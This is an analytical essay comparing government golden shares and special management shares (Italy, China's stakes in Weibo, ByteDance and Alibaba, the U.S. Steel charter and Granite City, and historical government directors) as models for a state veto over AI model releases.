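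Italy's government has to report to parliament by 30 June each year, and the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's *Relazione in materia di poteri speciali per l'anno 2025* (2026), the prime minister's office's latest report, accounts for every notification it received in 2025:

| Outcome | Notifications |
|---|---|
| Outside the scope of the law | 443 |
| Cleared without binding conditions | 410 |
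| Approved with conditions | 44 |
| Vetoed | 2 |
| Withdrawn, or returned as incomplete | 4 |
| Total | 903 |

Companies also sent 178 preliminary requests, mostly to check whether the law applied to them. Notifications rose from 8 in 2014 to 83 in 2019 and 342 in 2020, when Italy widened the law during the pandemic.

The Italian government issued two vetoes in response to 903 notifications, or about 0.2%. That count is as ambiguous as Britain's, but the Italian figures also show that the government approved deals on changed terms 22 times as often as it vetoed them. Its conditions can require a company, for example, to maintain supplies, protect sensitive information or continue its research.

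At least one recent veto has survived a court challenge. In March 2026 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, upheld the government's veto, imposed at the end of 2024, of a joint venture between the Italian start-up Manta Aircraft and a Chinese aviation company, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm.

The results for 5G mobile networks are the most relevant to AI, because the government reviews companies' 5G plans as well as their ownership. The law has covered contracts for 5G services since 2019, and companies now submit annual plans for approval. In 2025 the government approved 21 plans or updates and attached conditions to 15 of them. It attached conditions to only 29 of the 435 other notifications it decided under the law. This may be partly because 5G networks raise more security concerns than the average share purchase, but the difference still suggests that a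 government will intervene quite often when it regularly sees a company's plans.

AI companies already fall under Italy's golden power. Artificial intelligence accounted for 3.5% of the 2025 notifications that involved strategic assets. But the law mostly covers share purchases, mergers, reorganisations and similar transactions, so an Italian developer could release a model without notifying anyone. To change that, Italy would have to add model releases to the law, much as it added 5G contracts in 2019.

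## China's one-per-cent stakes in internet companies

Italy's law mostly concerns who owns a company, whereas Chinese state funds have gained a say over what internet companies publish, usually by buying 1% of a subsidiary. These stakes, called special management shares, are the closest existing thing to a government veto over an information product such as an AI model.

The idea was at first fairly friendly to private investors. China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged it in 2013 as part of a media reform. Sayari (2026), a firm that sells data on company ownership, says Xi's plan was for a government fund to take a small stake in a large media company, which could then raise private and foreign money and compete abroad while staying under some state influence. By 2016 the media regulator was advising state investors to demand at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review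 content, according to a Financial Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald.

### Why the state buys into a subsidiary

The clearest official account of such a stake comes from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Weibo's shares trade in America, so it has to describe its ownership to investors.

Those investors own part of Weibo Corporation, a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Chinese law prevents foreigners from owning more than half of an internet content provider, so the holding company doesn't own Beijing Weimeng Technology, which runs the network in China and holds the main operating licences and the domain names. Four employees of Weibo and its parent company, Sina, own 99% of Weimeng. They have signed contracts that give Weibo their votes and nearly all the economic benefits.

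The last 1% of Weimeng belongs to WangTouTongDa, which paid RMB 10.7 million (about $1.5 million) for it in April 2020. According to Weibo's annual report for 2025, WangTouTongDa may appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain content decisions and certain future financings. Weibo describes it as a "third-party minority stake holder". City A.M.'s *Beijing takes stakes in ByteDance and Weibo domestic entities* identifies WangTouTongDa's owner as the China Internet Investment Fund, set up by the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

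The fund was paying for the rights, since 1% of Weimeng is worth little as an investment. Weimeng and a smaller sister company bring in about 86% of Weibo's revenue, which was $1.76 billion in 2025, so the price looks very low, but the contracts move most of the profit elsewhere in the group. The fund also never signed the contracts that bind the four employees, so Weibo can replace any of those employees as a shareholder but cannot make the fund sell.

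### ByteDance

ByteDance owns the video app TikTok and, within China, the similar app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. On 30 April 2021, its subsidiary Beijing ByteDance Technology sold a 1% stake to a company called WangTouZhongWen, according to Euronews (2021). Three state entities own WangTouZhongWen, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, according to NDTV.

KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in TikTok owner ByteDance* gives the price of the stake as RMB 2 million, or about $309,000. The subsidiary was increasing its registered capital from RMB 10 million to RMB 200 million at the time, so the state paid 1% of the new total, with no premium for Douyin's popularity.

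The state's director was Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the regulator's division for supervising online commentary. When the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* named him in 2021, little was public about what he could do. The Financial Times later saw the subsidiary's charter and bylaws, which gave him these powers:

- He has one of three votes on business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the allocation of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.
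- The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, the person in charge of censorship.
- He can chair the company's content safety committee or choose somebody else to chair it.
- He can call a board meeting whenever he likes. Otherwise the board must meet at least once a quarter.

The NZ Herald article describes Wu as having the right to appoint the editor, but the clause it quotes only requires his consent to the company's choice. The difference may be small in practice, since he can reject candidates until the company offers one he likes. His say over dismissals may matter just as much, because it lets him stop the company from removing an editor who sides with the regulator.

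These powers suit a product that changes constantly. A board that meets four times a year cannot vote on individual videos, so the state has the right to approve the person who makes those decisions. A similar right might work for the internal use of an AI model, where there may be no launch to veto. A government could insist on approving whoever decides how a developer uses its own models. That person would still be paid by the developer, though, and would need to know what the models can do.

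We can only infer how Wu has used his powers. The documents show that he could have rejected an editor, but not that he ever did. He may not have needed to, since a company that knows who will judge its candidate can pick an acceptable one. In *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021), Bloomberg expected the seat to give the government "even more sway and insight". The insight is more certain than the sway, because a director can learn about the company's plans without winning any votes.

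### Which businesses the ByteDance stake reaches

ByteDance says the subsidiary in which the Chinese state holds 1% has the licences for Douyin and Toutiao and has "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". The claim about ownership is well supported, because TikTok belongs to ByteDance Ltd., an offshore company in which the state's stake gives it no shares. The American government's worries about TikTok led to separate negotiations over security.

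The claim about visibility and input is harder to check, because an ownership chart doesn't show who communicates with whom. ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing, and its managers could pass information between the two businesses or consider the government's wishes in both. The government might have had such influence even without the special management share, and the share is not evidence of it.

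The distinction did not reassure ByteDance's critics. According to The Information, the company renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service to try to reduce the confusion. So the stake caused ByteDance problems abroad even though it gave the state no formal rights there.

### Alibaba, Tencent and the others

In 2021 Oster and Osawa reported that investors and lawyers in China expected similar deals at Tencent, Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou. Kuaishou's main Chinese company did sell a 1% stake to the state-owned Beijing Radio and Television Station in 2022.

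The regulator's fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, on 4 January 2023. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the purpose was to tighten control over content on the video service Youku and the browser UCWeb. The subsidiary also gained a director named Zhou Mo. A mid-level official at the regulator has the same name, so the director is probably a government appointee.

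Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* says the Alibaba business in which the state holds a stake brings in about 4% of the group's revenue, so the stake doesn't cover most of Alibaba. The article also calls the shares "supervoting", but the state's known rights at ByteDance and Weibo are one of three board seats and several consent rights, with no extra votes. The state's rights at Alibaba are unclear.

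The Tencent stake, reportedly planned for one of the company's main Chinese subsidiaries, was still under negotiation in January 2023. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, wanted an investor from its home city of Shenzhen instead of the Beijing-based fund, and the streaming company Bilibili was pushing for one from Shanghai. The companies evidently cared which part of the state joined their boards. ECGI lists golden shares in Tencent and Alibaba among those the government acquired in 2023.

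### What the share adds to a licence

The Chinese government has considerable power over these companies even without owning shares in them. It can suspend or shut down a licensed website that breaks the content rules, or revoke its licence. During a crackdown that began in 2020, it stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, before it had bought a stake in Ant's founder, Alibaba.

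Some of this power applies before a product reaches the public. Regulations from 2018 cover internet services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company must carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service, expands what the service does or introduces new technology, and must send its report to the cybersecurity authorities and the police. The regulator also decides which outlets' reports other websites may republish, and the list it issued in August 2025 had 1,456 outlets, according to the China Media Project.

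Rules that took effect in March 2018 already required microblog services to have a chief editor. At ByteDance, the share gives the state a say in whom the company appoints to that post.

A state director with power over the editor adds to the government's control, because private platforms have had more freedom than newspapers and broadcasters. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* explains that traditional media need a sponsor to ensure they comply with the government's requirements, while digital platforms do not, and so keep more discretion over what to remove. The state director partly fills the sponsor's role.

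The share also lets the state intervene without doing much damage. The state can easily refuse to approve a badly chosen editor at Weibo, whereas it would be absurd to revoke the licence of a platform with 567 million monthly users (as of December 2025) over one editor.

But the share would be much weaker without the licence behind it. If a private insurance company owned the same 1% of Weimeng with the same vetoes, and Weibo ignored one, the insurer would have to go to court or arbitration. The state could do that too, or its regulators could suspend the website. Weibo also reports that Weimeng cannot get a licence for online video, because only state-owned or state-controlled companies qualify (the state's 1% evidently doesn't count as control). Operating without that licence can get the service suspended. A company that depends this much on official tolerance will probably listen to the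 regulator whoever its shareholders are.

The financing veto at Weibo is also narrower than the state's ordinary powers. It covers certain fundraising by Weimeng, but the Cayman parent raises money from foreign investors. When the parent issued convertible notes due in 2030, it had to file with China's securities regulator under rules that apply to Chinese companies generally.

A government with weaker regulators could therefore copy the ByteDance charter word for word and get much less out of it. The scholar Angela Xiao Wu argues that the platforms gave up some decision-making power in return for streams of news data, a key business asset. *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), which introduces her essay, also reports her finding that the shares have limited the companies' ability to profit from global markets. If she is right about the bargain, the state got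 its rights largely because it already controlled something the companies needed.

### Does it work, and for whom?

The Chinese arrangement is well designed for most of the problems that a veto over AI would face. The rights cover content directly. The state's director sits inside the company and can call meetings. At ByteDance, the director was a specialist in the field he supervised. The government had shown it was willing to hurt these companies, and it could enforce a refusal through their licences.

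There is less evidence about results. Angela Wu's account describes what the companies conceded but does not measure how much content changed. A researcher could count the posts Weibo deleted before and after April 2020 and compare the change with that on a platform that had no state shareholder, but the crackdown on technology companies began the same year, which would make the comparison difficult. Share prices are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The Alibaba purchase came just as the government was relaxing the crackdown, so Alibaba's shares could have risen because investors were relieved about regulation, even if they disliked the new director.

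Weibo must keep obscenity and incitement to ethnic hatred off its network, but also anything that harms "the dignity or interests of the state", spreads rumours or disturbs social order. A decade before the Financial Times investigation, Wu Shugang had posted on Weibo that traitors who preached human rights and freedom should go to hell. An editor who removes criticism of the Party is doing a good job by the government's standards, although most standards outside China would class that as censorship.

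This objection also applies to AI, since a chatbot's answers can embarrass officials as easily as a social media post can. A government with a general veto over releases could block a model because it helps people make weapons or because it gives frank answers about corruption, and outsiders might not learn the reason. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech would restrict the government's power to block a model for its frank answers. Weibo's description of the state's rights and the ByteDance clause about the editor set no limits on the grounds for refusal. The rules for Belgium's golden shares, which the European court upheld, included such limits, along with written reasons and a right of appeal. A veto with those safeguards would be harder to abuse but slower than the Chinese version.

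### State money in AI developers

By 2026 the Chinese state was also a major investor in AI. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a technology sector that relies heavily on state-backed money. The best-known example is DeepSeek, whose models compete with those of the American laboratories. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined its funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

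That gives the state an equity stake in DeepSeek, but not necessarily a veto. No state fund has been shown to hold a board seat or consent right at DeepSeek like those at Beijing ByteDance. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have guarded his control. In June, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the company's fundraising had strengthened Liang's hold on it, partly because he led the round himself.

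ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also develop large AI models. The known special rights at ByteDance would cover its models only if the subsidiary where the state has a director operated them, and even then, those rights were written for videos and news. An editor-in-chief who can take down a video can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

Special rights at an AI developer could also exist without outsiders knowing. ECGI suggests the Alibaba and Tencent stakes may be only the visible part of a wider network of state influence through layers of shareholdings, though it gives no figures. At ByteDance, company records revealed the new shareholder within four months, but the public learned of the director's powers over content only when journalists obtained the charter.

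## The U.S. Steel golden share

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* points out that, a few months before the US government acquired its own golden share, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a law to remove companies with Chinese golden shares from American stock exchanges. The American share came out of Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel. Nippon, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy the company in December 2023 in a deal worth $14.9 billion. CFIUS referred the decision to President Joe Biden, who prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025.

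Donald Trump had also campaigned against the deal, but in April he ordered CFIUS to review it again. On 13 June he allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, according to Friedman and colleagues, and the sale closed on 18 June. Nippon paid $55 a share, the same as its original offer, DW reports. To win approval, it made new commitments to the government instead of paying stockholders more: about $11 billion of investment by 2028, a board with an American majority, and the golden share.

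The golden share is a single share of Class G preferred stock. It pays no dividend, and the government cannot transfer it. It lets the government appoint one director and veto certain actions.

Lawyers disagreed about how new the arrangement was. The law firm Cravath saw a significant break with CFIUS practice. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global (2025) that the result was not so different from the usual CFIUS conditions, which can include a government-approved director. But he knew of no earlier case in which the government had received stock or required a company to make capital investments.

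### Ten actions that need consent

U.S. Steel filed its new charter with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Techdirt reprints the article that lists the consent rights:

| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Until |
|---|---|
| Change its charter, with some exceptions | No end date |
| Change its name, leave Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | No end date |
| Reduce, waive or delay the promised investments | No end date |
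| Close, idle or sell Granite City Works in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
| Depart from the government's recommendations on trade actions | No end date |
| Make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | No end date |
| Let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market index | No end date |
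| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | No end date |
| Cut employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Materially change where it gets raw materials and steel in the US, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers | No end date |

(The charter treats the two rows on plants as one item, which makes ten.)

Some of these rights are narrower than the veto over pricing and executive pay that Techdirt describes. The price clause only sets a floor, and the pay clause only prevents cuts in base salary. The floor applies only to spot sales, which S&P Global says made up 24% of 2024 sales in U.S. Steel's flat-rolled business and 44% in its mini mills.

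The list also omits a right that the companies announced, to block transfers of production or jobs out of the United States. Friedman and colleagues include this right among the government's powers, as does Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The charter's clauses on plants and sourcing cover some of these transfers. The rest may be covered in the national security agreement, but the parties had not published its full text when Associated Press reported on it.

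An unusual clause covers trade actions, such as filing a complaint against foreign steelmakers under American law. Without consent, U.S. Steel may not "fail to follow" the recommendation of the Treasury and Commerce departments on these actions. The clause is written as a veto but works as an instruction, because the company needs permission to disobey. A government could use the same wording for an AI model already in service, so that the developer would need consent to keep running the model once the government had recommended suspending it.

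The investment clause also requires the company to act, and it would be harder to enforce. Bauerle Danzman asks how the government would make Nippon spend the promised money if the steel market weakened. A court can stop a sale much more easily than it can make a struggling company build a mill. The clause also depends on U.S. Steel getting its permits quickly, so the company would have an excuse if they came late.

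### Who gives consent

While Trump is president, he or a person he designates must give consent in writing. At any other time, consent must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the security agreement. When the Associated Press asked why, the White House replied that the share belonged to "whoever the president is". The charter doesn't support that, because it names Trump and gives no other president a direct right.

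The difference may be small in practice. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the departments report to the president anyway. But two departments would presumably have to agree and put their decision in writing, while Trump can decide alone.

U.S. Steel won some say over who would judge its requests. The charter bars anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace the company's chief executive, from serving as Trump's designee. An AI developer that agreed to a release veto would have a similar reason to bar its competitors' investors from exercising the veto.

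On 20 November 2025, five months after the sale closed, Trump named William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, as his designee in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025). The letter cites the Sixth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation, but The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies the June text as the Fifth, so some of the wording may have changed. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) attributes powers to Kimmitt that match the earlier list, including vetoes over closing plants and moving the headquarters.

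### Void from the start

Under the charter, any listed act taken without consent is "null and void ab initio, ultra vires and of no force or effect". *Ab initio* means from the start, and *ultra vires* means beyond the company's legal powers.

The word "void" matters because a voidable act can become too old to challenge, as the Moelis case showed. But section 124 of the Delaware Code limits the *ultra vires* argument. No court has decided how that section applies to the U.S. Steel clause, or whether the share itself is lawful.

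Even if a court enforced the clause exactly as written, it would work much better against some acts than others. If U.S. Steel sold a mill without consent, the sale would be void and the buyer would not own the mill. If it cut salaries, the workers could claim the missing pay. But if it stopped production at a plant, declaring the stoppage void would not restart production, and the government would still need a court to order the company to resume it. A similar clause would help even less after an AI company published model weights, because a ruling would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

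### Granite City, September 2025

Granite City Works, a steel plant in southern Illinois near St. Louis, had about 800 workers at the time. U.S. Steel had idled one of its two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023, so the plant no longer made steel but rolled slabs from elsewhere into sheet for pipes, containers, cars and buildings.

In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at its Granite City plant that slab processing there would stop in November. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*, dates the notice to about two weeks before 20 September, while The Japan Times places the company's announcement in the week before the 19th. U.S. Steel planned to concentrate slab processing at its Mon Valley and Gary plants. It said it would keep Granite City in working order, with no layoffs or pay cuts. Value the Markets' *US Steel changes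 course and will keep processing raw steel* reports that this promise ran at least until 2027, when the plant's protection under the security agreement expires.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then learned of the plan. Paoli does not explain how, but U.S. Steel had already told 800 people and explained its reasons publicly. Nobody has reported that the company asked for consent first.

Lutnick called David Burritt, U.S. Steel's chief executive, and said he would not let the plant stop and that Trump would use the golden share. The exact day of the call is not public. Lutnick also told CNBC that paying workers at an idle plant was "nonsense".

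On Friday 19 September, within days of the call, U.S. Steel reversed its decision. It said it would supply Granite City with slabs indefinitely and had "found a solution", which it did not describe. The Wall Street Journal reported Lutnick's intervention the same day. The United Steelworkers union, which had opposed the Nippon deal, accused the company of trying to "wiggle out of its commitments". On Saturday the Illinois congresswoman Nikki Budzinski celebrated the reversal and attributed it to pressure on the company.

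The White House confirmed on Monday 22 September that it had intervened. U.S. Steel declined to discuss the intervention but insisted that it was complying fully with the agreement, according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). Three months earlier, Nippon's chief executive, Eiji Hashimoto, had said the golden share would not block any management action that Nippon considered appropriate, according to Business Day's *Nippon Steel unfazed by US golden share* (2025).

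### A threat or a veto?

Accounts differ on whether Trump invoked the golden share or only threatened to. The Japan Times, citing the Journal, reports that Lutnick told Burritt on the call that Trump "was invoking" the share. In Paoli's account of the call, Trump had not yet used it but would. The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

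The White House's wording fits the known facts best. There is no sign that U.S. Steel requested consent or that Trump refused it in writing. The Granite City case resembles the National Power case of 1996, in which an American buyer gave up before the British minister had anything to refuse. The evidence that the threat worked is stronger for Granite City, because U.S. Steel had already announced its decision and set a date.

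Trump might not have won a formal dispute. The charter bars U.S. Steel from idling Granite City before June 2027 but makes an exception for "Temporary Idling". The company could have argued that a fully staffed plant, ready to restart, was at most temporarily idle. The government could have answered that a steel plant with no steel to process is idle in the ordinary sense and that the company had given no date for resuming work.

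This uncertainty also affects which plans the government hears about, because a company asks for consent only if it thinks it needs to. U.S. Steel apparently thought it didn't need consent for this plan. An AI developer could take the same view of using a new model internally, and the government probably wouldn't learn of it from the news.

### The empty board seat

A director appointed under the golden share could have warned the government about Granite City before the workers heard. Trump had been able to appoint one since June, but he seems to have left the seat empty until November. The letter that made Kimmitt the designee also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the Class G director. It does not mention a predecessor, and no earlier appointment is publicly known.

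So the government probably stopped the Granite City plan without its own director on the board, though it may have had other sources inside the company. Friedman and colleagues describe a Government Security Committee of three independent directors, who report to both the board and the government. Nippon appoints two independent directors, subject to CFIUS's approval, so the Class G director is presumably the third. Even with Shapiro's seat empty, the other two could have told the government about the plan, but nobody has reported that they did.

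Shapiro cannot block much by voting. Nippon may appoint up to eight directors, so he could lose eight to one, like the government's director at Northgate Harbour.

### Why the threat worked

U.S. Steel's plans were easy to discover. Workers notice when a steel plant stops, and those at Granite City had a union and a member of Congress to complain to. Lutnick could also understand what was at stake without technical expertise, whereas an official deciding whether to block an AI model would have to interpret test results that the developer might have selected.

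The government also had about two months to call the company, argue with it and, if necessary, request an injunction, because U.S. Steel gave notice in early September of a stop in November. An AI developer, by contrast, can publish a model's weights the day it decides to.

The decision was also easy to reverse. U.S. Steel had not yet stopped the work, dismissed anyone or sold the machinery, so it only had to keep sending slabs. If the government had waited until December, the company could probably still have restarted processing at some cost. A developer can similarly withdraw a hosted AI model after launch, although this does not undo what users have already done with it.

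Politics also helped, because saving a plant in Illinois is popular and a Japanese company bore most of the cost of running it. A government that blocked a useful AI model would face immediate complaints from the model's users, and nobody could show that the block had prevented an accident.

### The union talks of 2026

The golden share also came up in U.S. Steel's negotiations with the United Steelworkers, whose contract expired on 1 September 2026. In July, the company had offered a five-year contract with an 18% wage increase. Health costs were the main obstacle, according to *Steelworkers pacts with U.S. Steel, Cleveland Cliffs expire* (Gruenberg, 2026). The union said the proposed health terms would wipe out any raise. The two sides extended the old contract while they talked.

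Labour scholars expected the share to affect the bargaining but disagreed about how. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), Alvin Velazquez of Indiana University argues that the share gave the union leverage over matters that are usually hard to negotiate, such as where the company runs its plants. Lee Adler of Cornell thought the restrictions on the company were serious enough to slow the talks, and observers warned that the company might hesitate to promise higher pay when it could not freely change its investments. The share also does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants in America, which had been one of the union's main fears about the takeover.

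The United Steelworkers and U.S. Steel reached a tentative four-year agreement on 19 November. It includes $4.5 billion of investment at union sites, and the union said this gave workers more security than the national security agreement alone, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The union had not yet set a date for its members to vote.

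It is hard to credit the golden share with these terms, because Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival steelmaker in which the government has no such share, had agreed a deal with the same union a few days earlier. Inside INdiana Business' *Cleveland-Cliffs, United Steelworkers reach agreement on labor contracts* (2026) reports that the deal raised base wages by more than 18%, protected workers from higher health premiums and committed the company to invest in its plants. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the union negotiates with both companies in parallel and uses concessions from one to press the other. If the golden share strengthened the union at U.S. Steel, workers at Cleveland-Cliffs could have benefited too.

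### Granite City after June 2027

The Granite City plant has done better since the dispute than either side predicted. In December 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would restart one of the plant's two idle blast furnaces, and the company's *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2026) confirmed on 30 March that the plant was making steel again. The company hired about 400 people for the furnace and had expected these hires to bring the workforce to about 1,200.

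The golden share could not have required the restart, since it only covers closing, idling or selling the plant. U.S. Steel attributes the restart to customer demand and says the share had nothing to do with it, according to SMM's *US Steel Restarts Blast Furnace at Granite City Works* (2025). But in U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2025), Burritt said the decision followed "several months" of studying demand, so the company was probably studying demand around the time it planned to stop sending slabs to the plant. Orders may have improved during the autumn, or the company may have wanted to please Washington.

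From 18 June 2027, U.S. Steel can close, idle or sell Granite City without asking for consent, while its other plants keep their protection for another eight years. The company has not announced its plans for the plant. *Prereleases* (2026), U.S. Steel's list of press releases, shows large investments elsewhere during 2026, including nearly $3 billion for a new mill at Mon Valley and $1.9 billion for an iron plant in Arkansas, but none at Granite City. The tentative union contract may offer the plant some protection, because it covers sites in Illinois and includes commitments to maintain operations. If members approve it, the contract will run well beyond June 2027.

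The expiry will also provide better evidence about the golden share than the September telephone call did. If U.S. Steel idles the plant soon afterwards while demand for steel is steady, the share was probably keeping it open. If the plant keeps running, the reason will be less clear, because the furnace may simply be profitable or the union contract may be keeping it open. The company evidently had the date in mind in 2025, when it promised to keep paying the Granite City workers at least until 2027.

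## Government-appointed directors and what they were told

David Shapiro has been the government's director at U.S. Steel since November 2025, but the public does not know what he has learned. There is better evidence from four older boards about what government directors are told. Some comes from government directors who wrote to the President about what their colleagues were hiding, and some from ministers and congressional committees who later had to answer questions about the companies.

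### The Second Bank of the United States

Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for 20 years. It was a mostly private company that looked after the federal government's money. The government owned a fifth of its capital and appointed five of its 25 directors. Treasury Secretary Roger Taney wrote in his *Report from the Secretary of the Treasury* of December 1833 that these five were supposed to get to know all the Bank's business and tell the authorities about any misconduct that threatened the public interest.

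President Andrew Jackson wanted to get rid of the Bank. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to renew its charter, and the following spring he asked the government directors what they knew about unusual proceedings on its board.

Three of the government's directors replied by letter on 22 April 1833. The charter required at least seven directors to be present when the board did business, and the government's directors could attend any such meeting. But the Bank had moved many of its most important decisions to an exchange committee. The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, picked the committee's members, and nobody could attend without his approval. No government director had sat on it since the start of the year. The committee made loans that most of the board did not know about at the time. According to Taney's summary of the letter, this kept a minority of directors from voting on one loan, although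 there were apparently enough of them to stop it.

The committee also worked against the Treasury. The government wanted to pay off some federal bonds that carried 3% interest, and Taney says the committee's secret dealings forced the government to keep owing money it was ready to repay.

Jackson then asked the directors to examine the Bank's expenses, and four of them reported in August. Spending on stationery and printing had been $3,766 in the second half of 1829. It reached $29,980 in the first half of 1831 and $26,544 in the second half of 1832, when Jackson was running for re-election. Much of the money paid for pamphlets, speeches and newspaper articles in the Bank's favour, including a review of Jackson's veto. The board had authorised Biddle to spend whatever he liked on such material. The directors could not find out who had received about $20,000 of the money or what it was for.

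The four government-appointed directors had access to the account books, but the books gave so little detail that they had to work through individual bills and receipts. They asked the cashier for a full statement and did not get one. When they proposed at a board meeting that the cashier produce it, only one other director supported them. The board passed a resolution expressing confidence in Biddle and asking him to carry on. The four directors told Jackson that only an agent with direct authority from the executive could get more exact figures.

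Taney stopped depositing federal money in the Bank on 1 October 1833, and he sent both reports to Congress as part of his explanation. He wrote that appointing government directors was an "idle ceremony" if the Bank could transfer its business to a secret committee.

This is the best evidence that government directors changed a decision, but it is weaker than it looks. Taney also wrote that he would have moved the money even if there had been no misconduct, because the charter was due to expire in 1836 and a sudden withdrawal at the end would have caused chaos. The directors mostly supplied evidence for something Jackson already wanted to do. They were also his own appointees, reporting at his request on an institution he hated. Their facts were still probably right, since by Jackson's account the Bank did not deny the spending and argued only that it was entitled to do it.

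The government directors then lost their seats. On 27 February 1834 the Senate rejected Henry Gilpin, one of the four, by 24 votes to 20 (Voteview, *23rd Congress > Senate > Vote 11*) and his colleague Hugh McElderry by 25 to 20 (*23rd Congress > Senate > Vote 13*). Jackson nominated them again in March, complaining that the Senate was punishing them for doing their duty. The Senate refused again, and The Spectator reported in June that Jackson would not name anyone else. The one government director the Senate had approved declined the job, so the Bank's board, which had outvoted the government directors, no longer had any.

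### Union Pacific

Thirty years later, Congress seemed to have learned from this. Union Pacific was building part of the first transcontinental railway with federal land and loans, and the Pacific Railroad Act of 1864 gave the government five of the company's 20 directors. At least one of them had to sit on every committee, which closed the gap Biddle had used. The act also required them to answer the Interior Secretary's questions and to pass on anything his department ought to know.

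These rules did not prevent one of the largest frauds of the century. In 1864 Thomas Durant, Union Pacific's vice president, bought a dormant finance company and renamed it Crédit Mobilier. According to HistoryNet, he used it to overcharge the railway for construction. Several of Crédit Mobilier's investors sat on the railway's board, so they were on both sides of the contracts. A congressional committee concluded in 1873 that the most lucrative contract had produced almost $30 million in profits.

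By then the public knew that politicians had received Crédit Mobilier stock. The House of Representatives appointed a committee to find out whether Representative Oakes Ames had used the stock to bribe other members. The inquiry also covered James Brooks, a congressman from New York who had been a government director of Union Pacific. He had obtained Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name, and the House censured him in February 1873.

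Brooks had a seat on the board and a legal duty to inform the government, but he also had a financial reason to keep quiet. His case doesn't show what the other government directors knew. They almost certainly knew that Crédit Mobilier was building the railway, but they may not have known that the price was a swindle or who would collect the profit.

The government then sued and lost. The Federal Judicial Center's *United States v. Union Pacific Railroad Co* traces the case from a federal court in Connecticut in 1873 to the Supreme Court, which upheld the judgment in 1879. The courts held that the directors had wronged the company, so only Union Pacific could recover the money. Neither the federal aid nor the presence of government-appointed directors on the board gave the government a claim of its own.

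Testimony from a later inquiry suggests what a conscientious director would have found in the records. In the House Judiciary Committee's *The Disposal of the Subsidies Granted Certain Railroad Companies*, Benjamin Ham, a former auditor of Union Pacific, testified in 1876 that about $250,000 of the company's bonds had disappeared in 1869. The company was still paying interest on them to whoever presented the coupons. Ham had suggested tracing the holders through those payments, but he did not know whether anyone had tried. Another $110,000 in government bonds had gone missing, and nobody could trace them because the company had not recorded their numbers.

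So a director with full access to a company's papers still depends on how complete and accurate they are. A director at an AI developer could read the results of every safety test and still miss a danger that nobody had tested for. Managers who wanted to keep a result from the board could avoid running the test.

### Anglo-Persian's two directors

The British government made a stronger arrangement with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. In 1914 the Admiralty wanted a secure supply of oil for the navy, so the government agreed to buy £2 million of ordinary shares, along with small amounts of preference shares and debt (The Spectator, 1914). This gave it 53% of the company. It could also appoint two directors with a veto over everything the company and its subsidiaries did (Encyclopaedia Iranica, *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*).

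Either of the government's directors could veto any resolution of the board or its committees. A majority of the other directors could then appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty, and the veto would not take effect until the two departments had considered the matter. Both government directors belonged to every committee, though the Treasury expected that usually only one would attend, and sometimes neither.

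The Treasury thought it unwise to limit the veto in the company's articles. It preferred to write a letter, which Sir John Bradbury signed on 20 May 1914, saying that the government would use the veto only on matters of general policy, such as:

- activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the company or a change in its status
- new oilfields and the location of wells
- sales of oil to foreigners, or unusually long contracts with anyone else that might endanger the navy's supply

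The letter was an assurance and did not bind the government. In it, the government also promised to consider the company's finances before interfering, since it had invested so much money in the company. The public did not see the text until the government published it in Hansard (1929).

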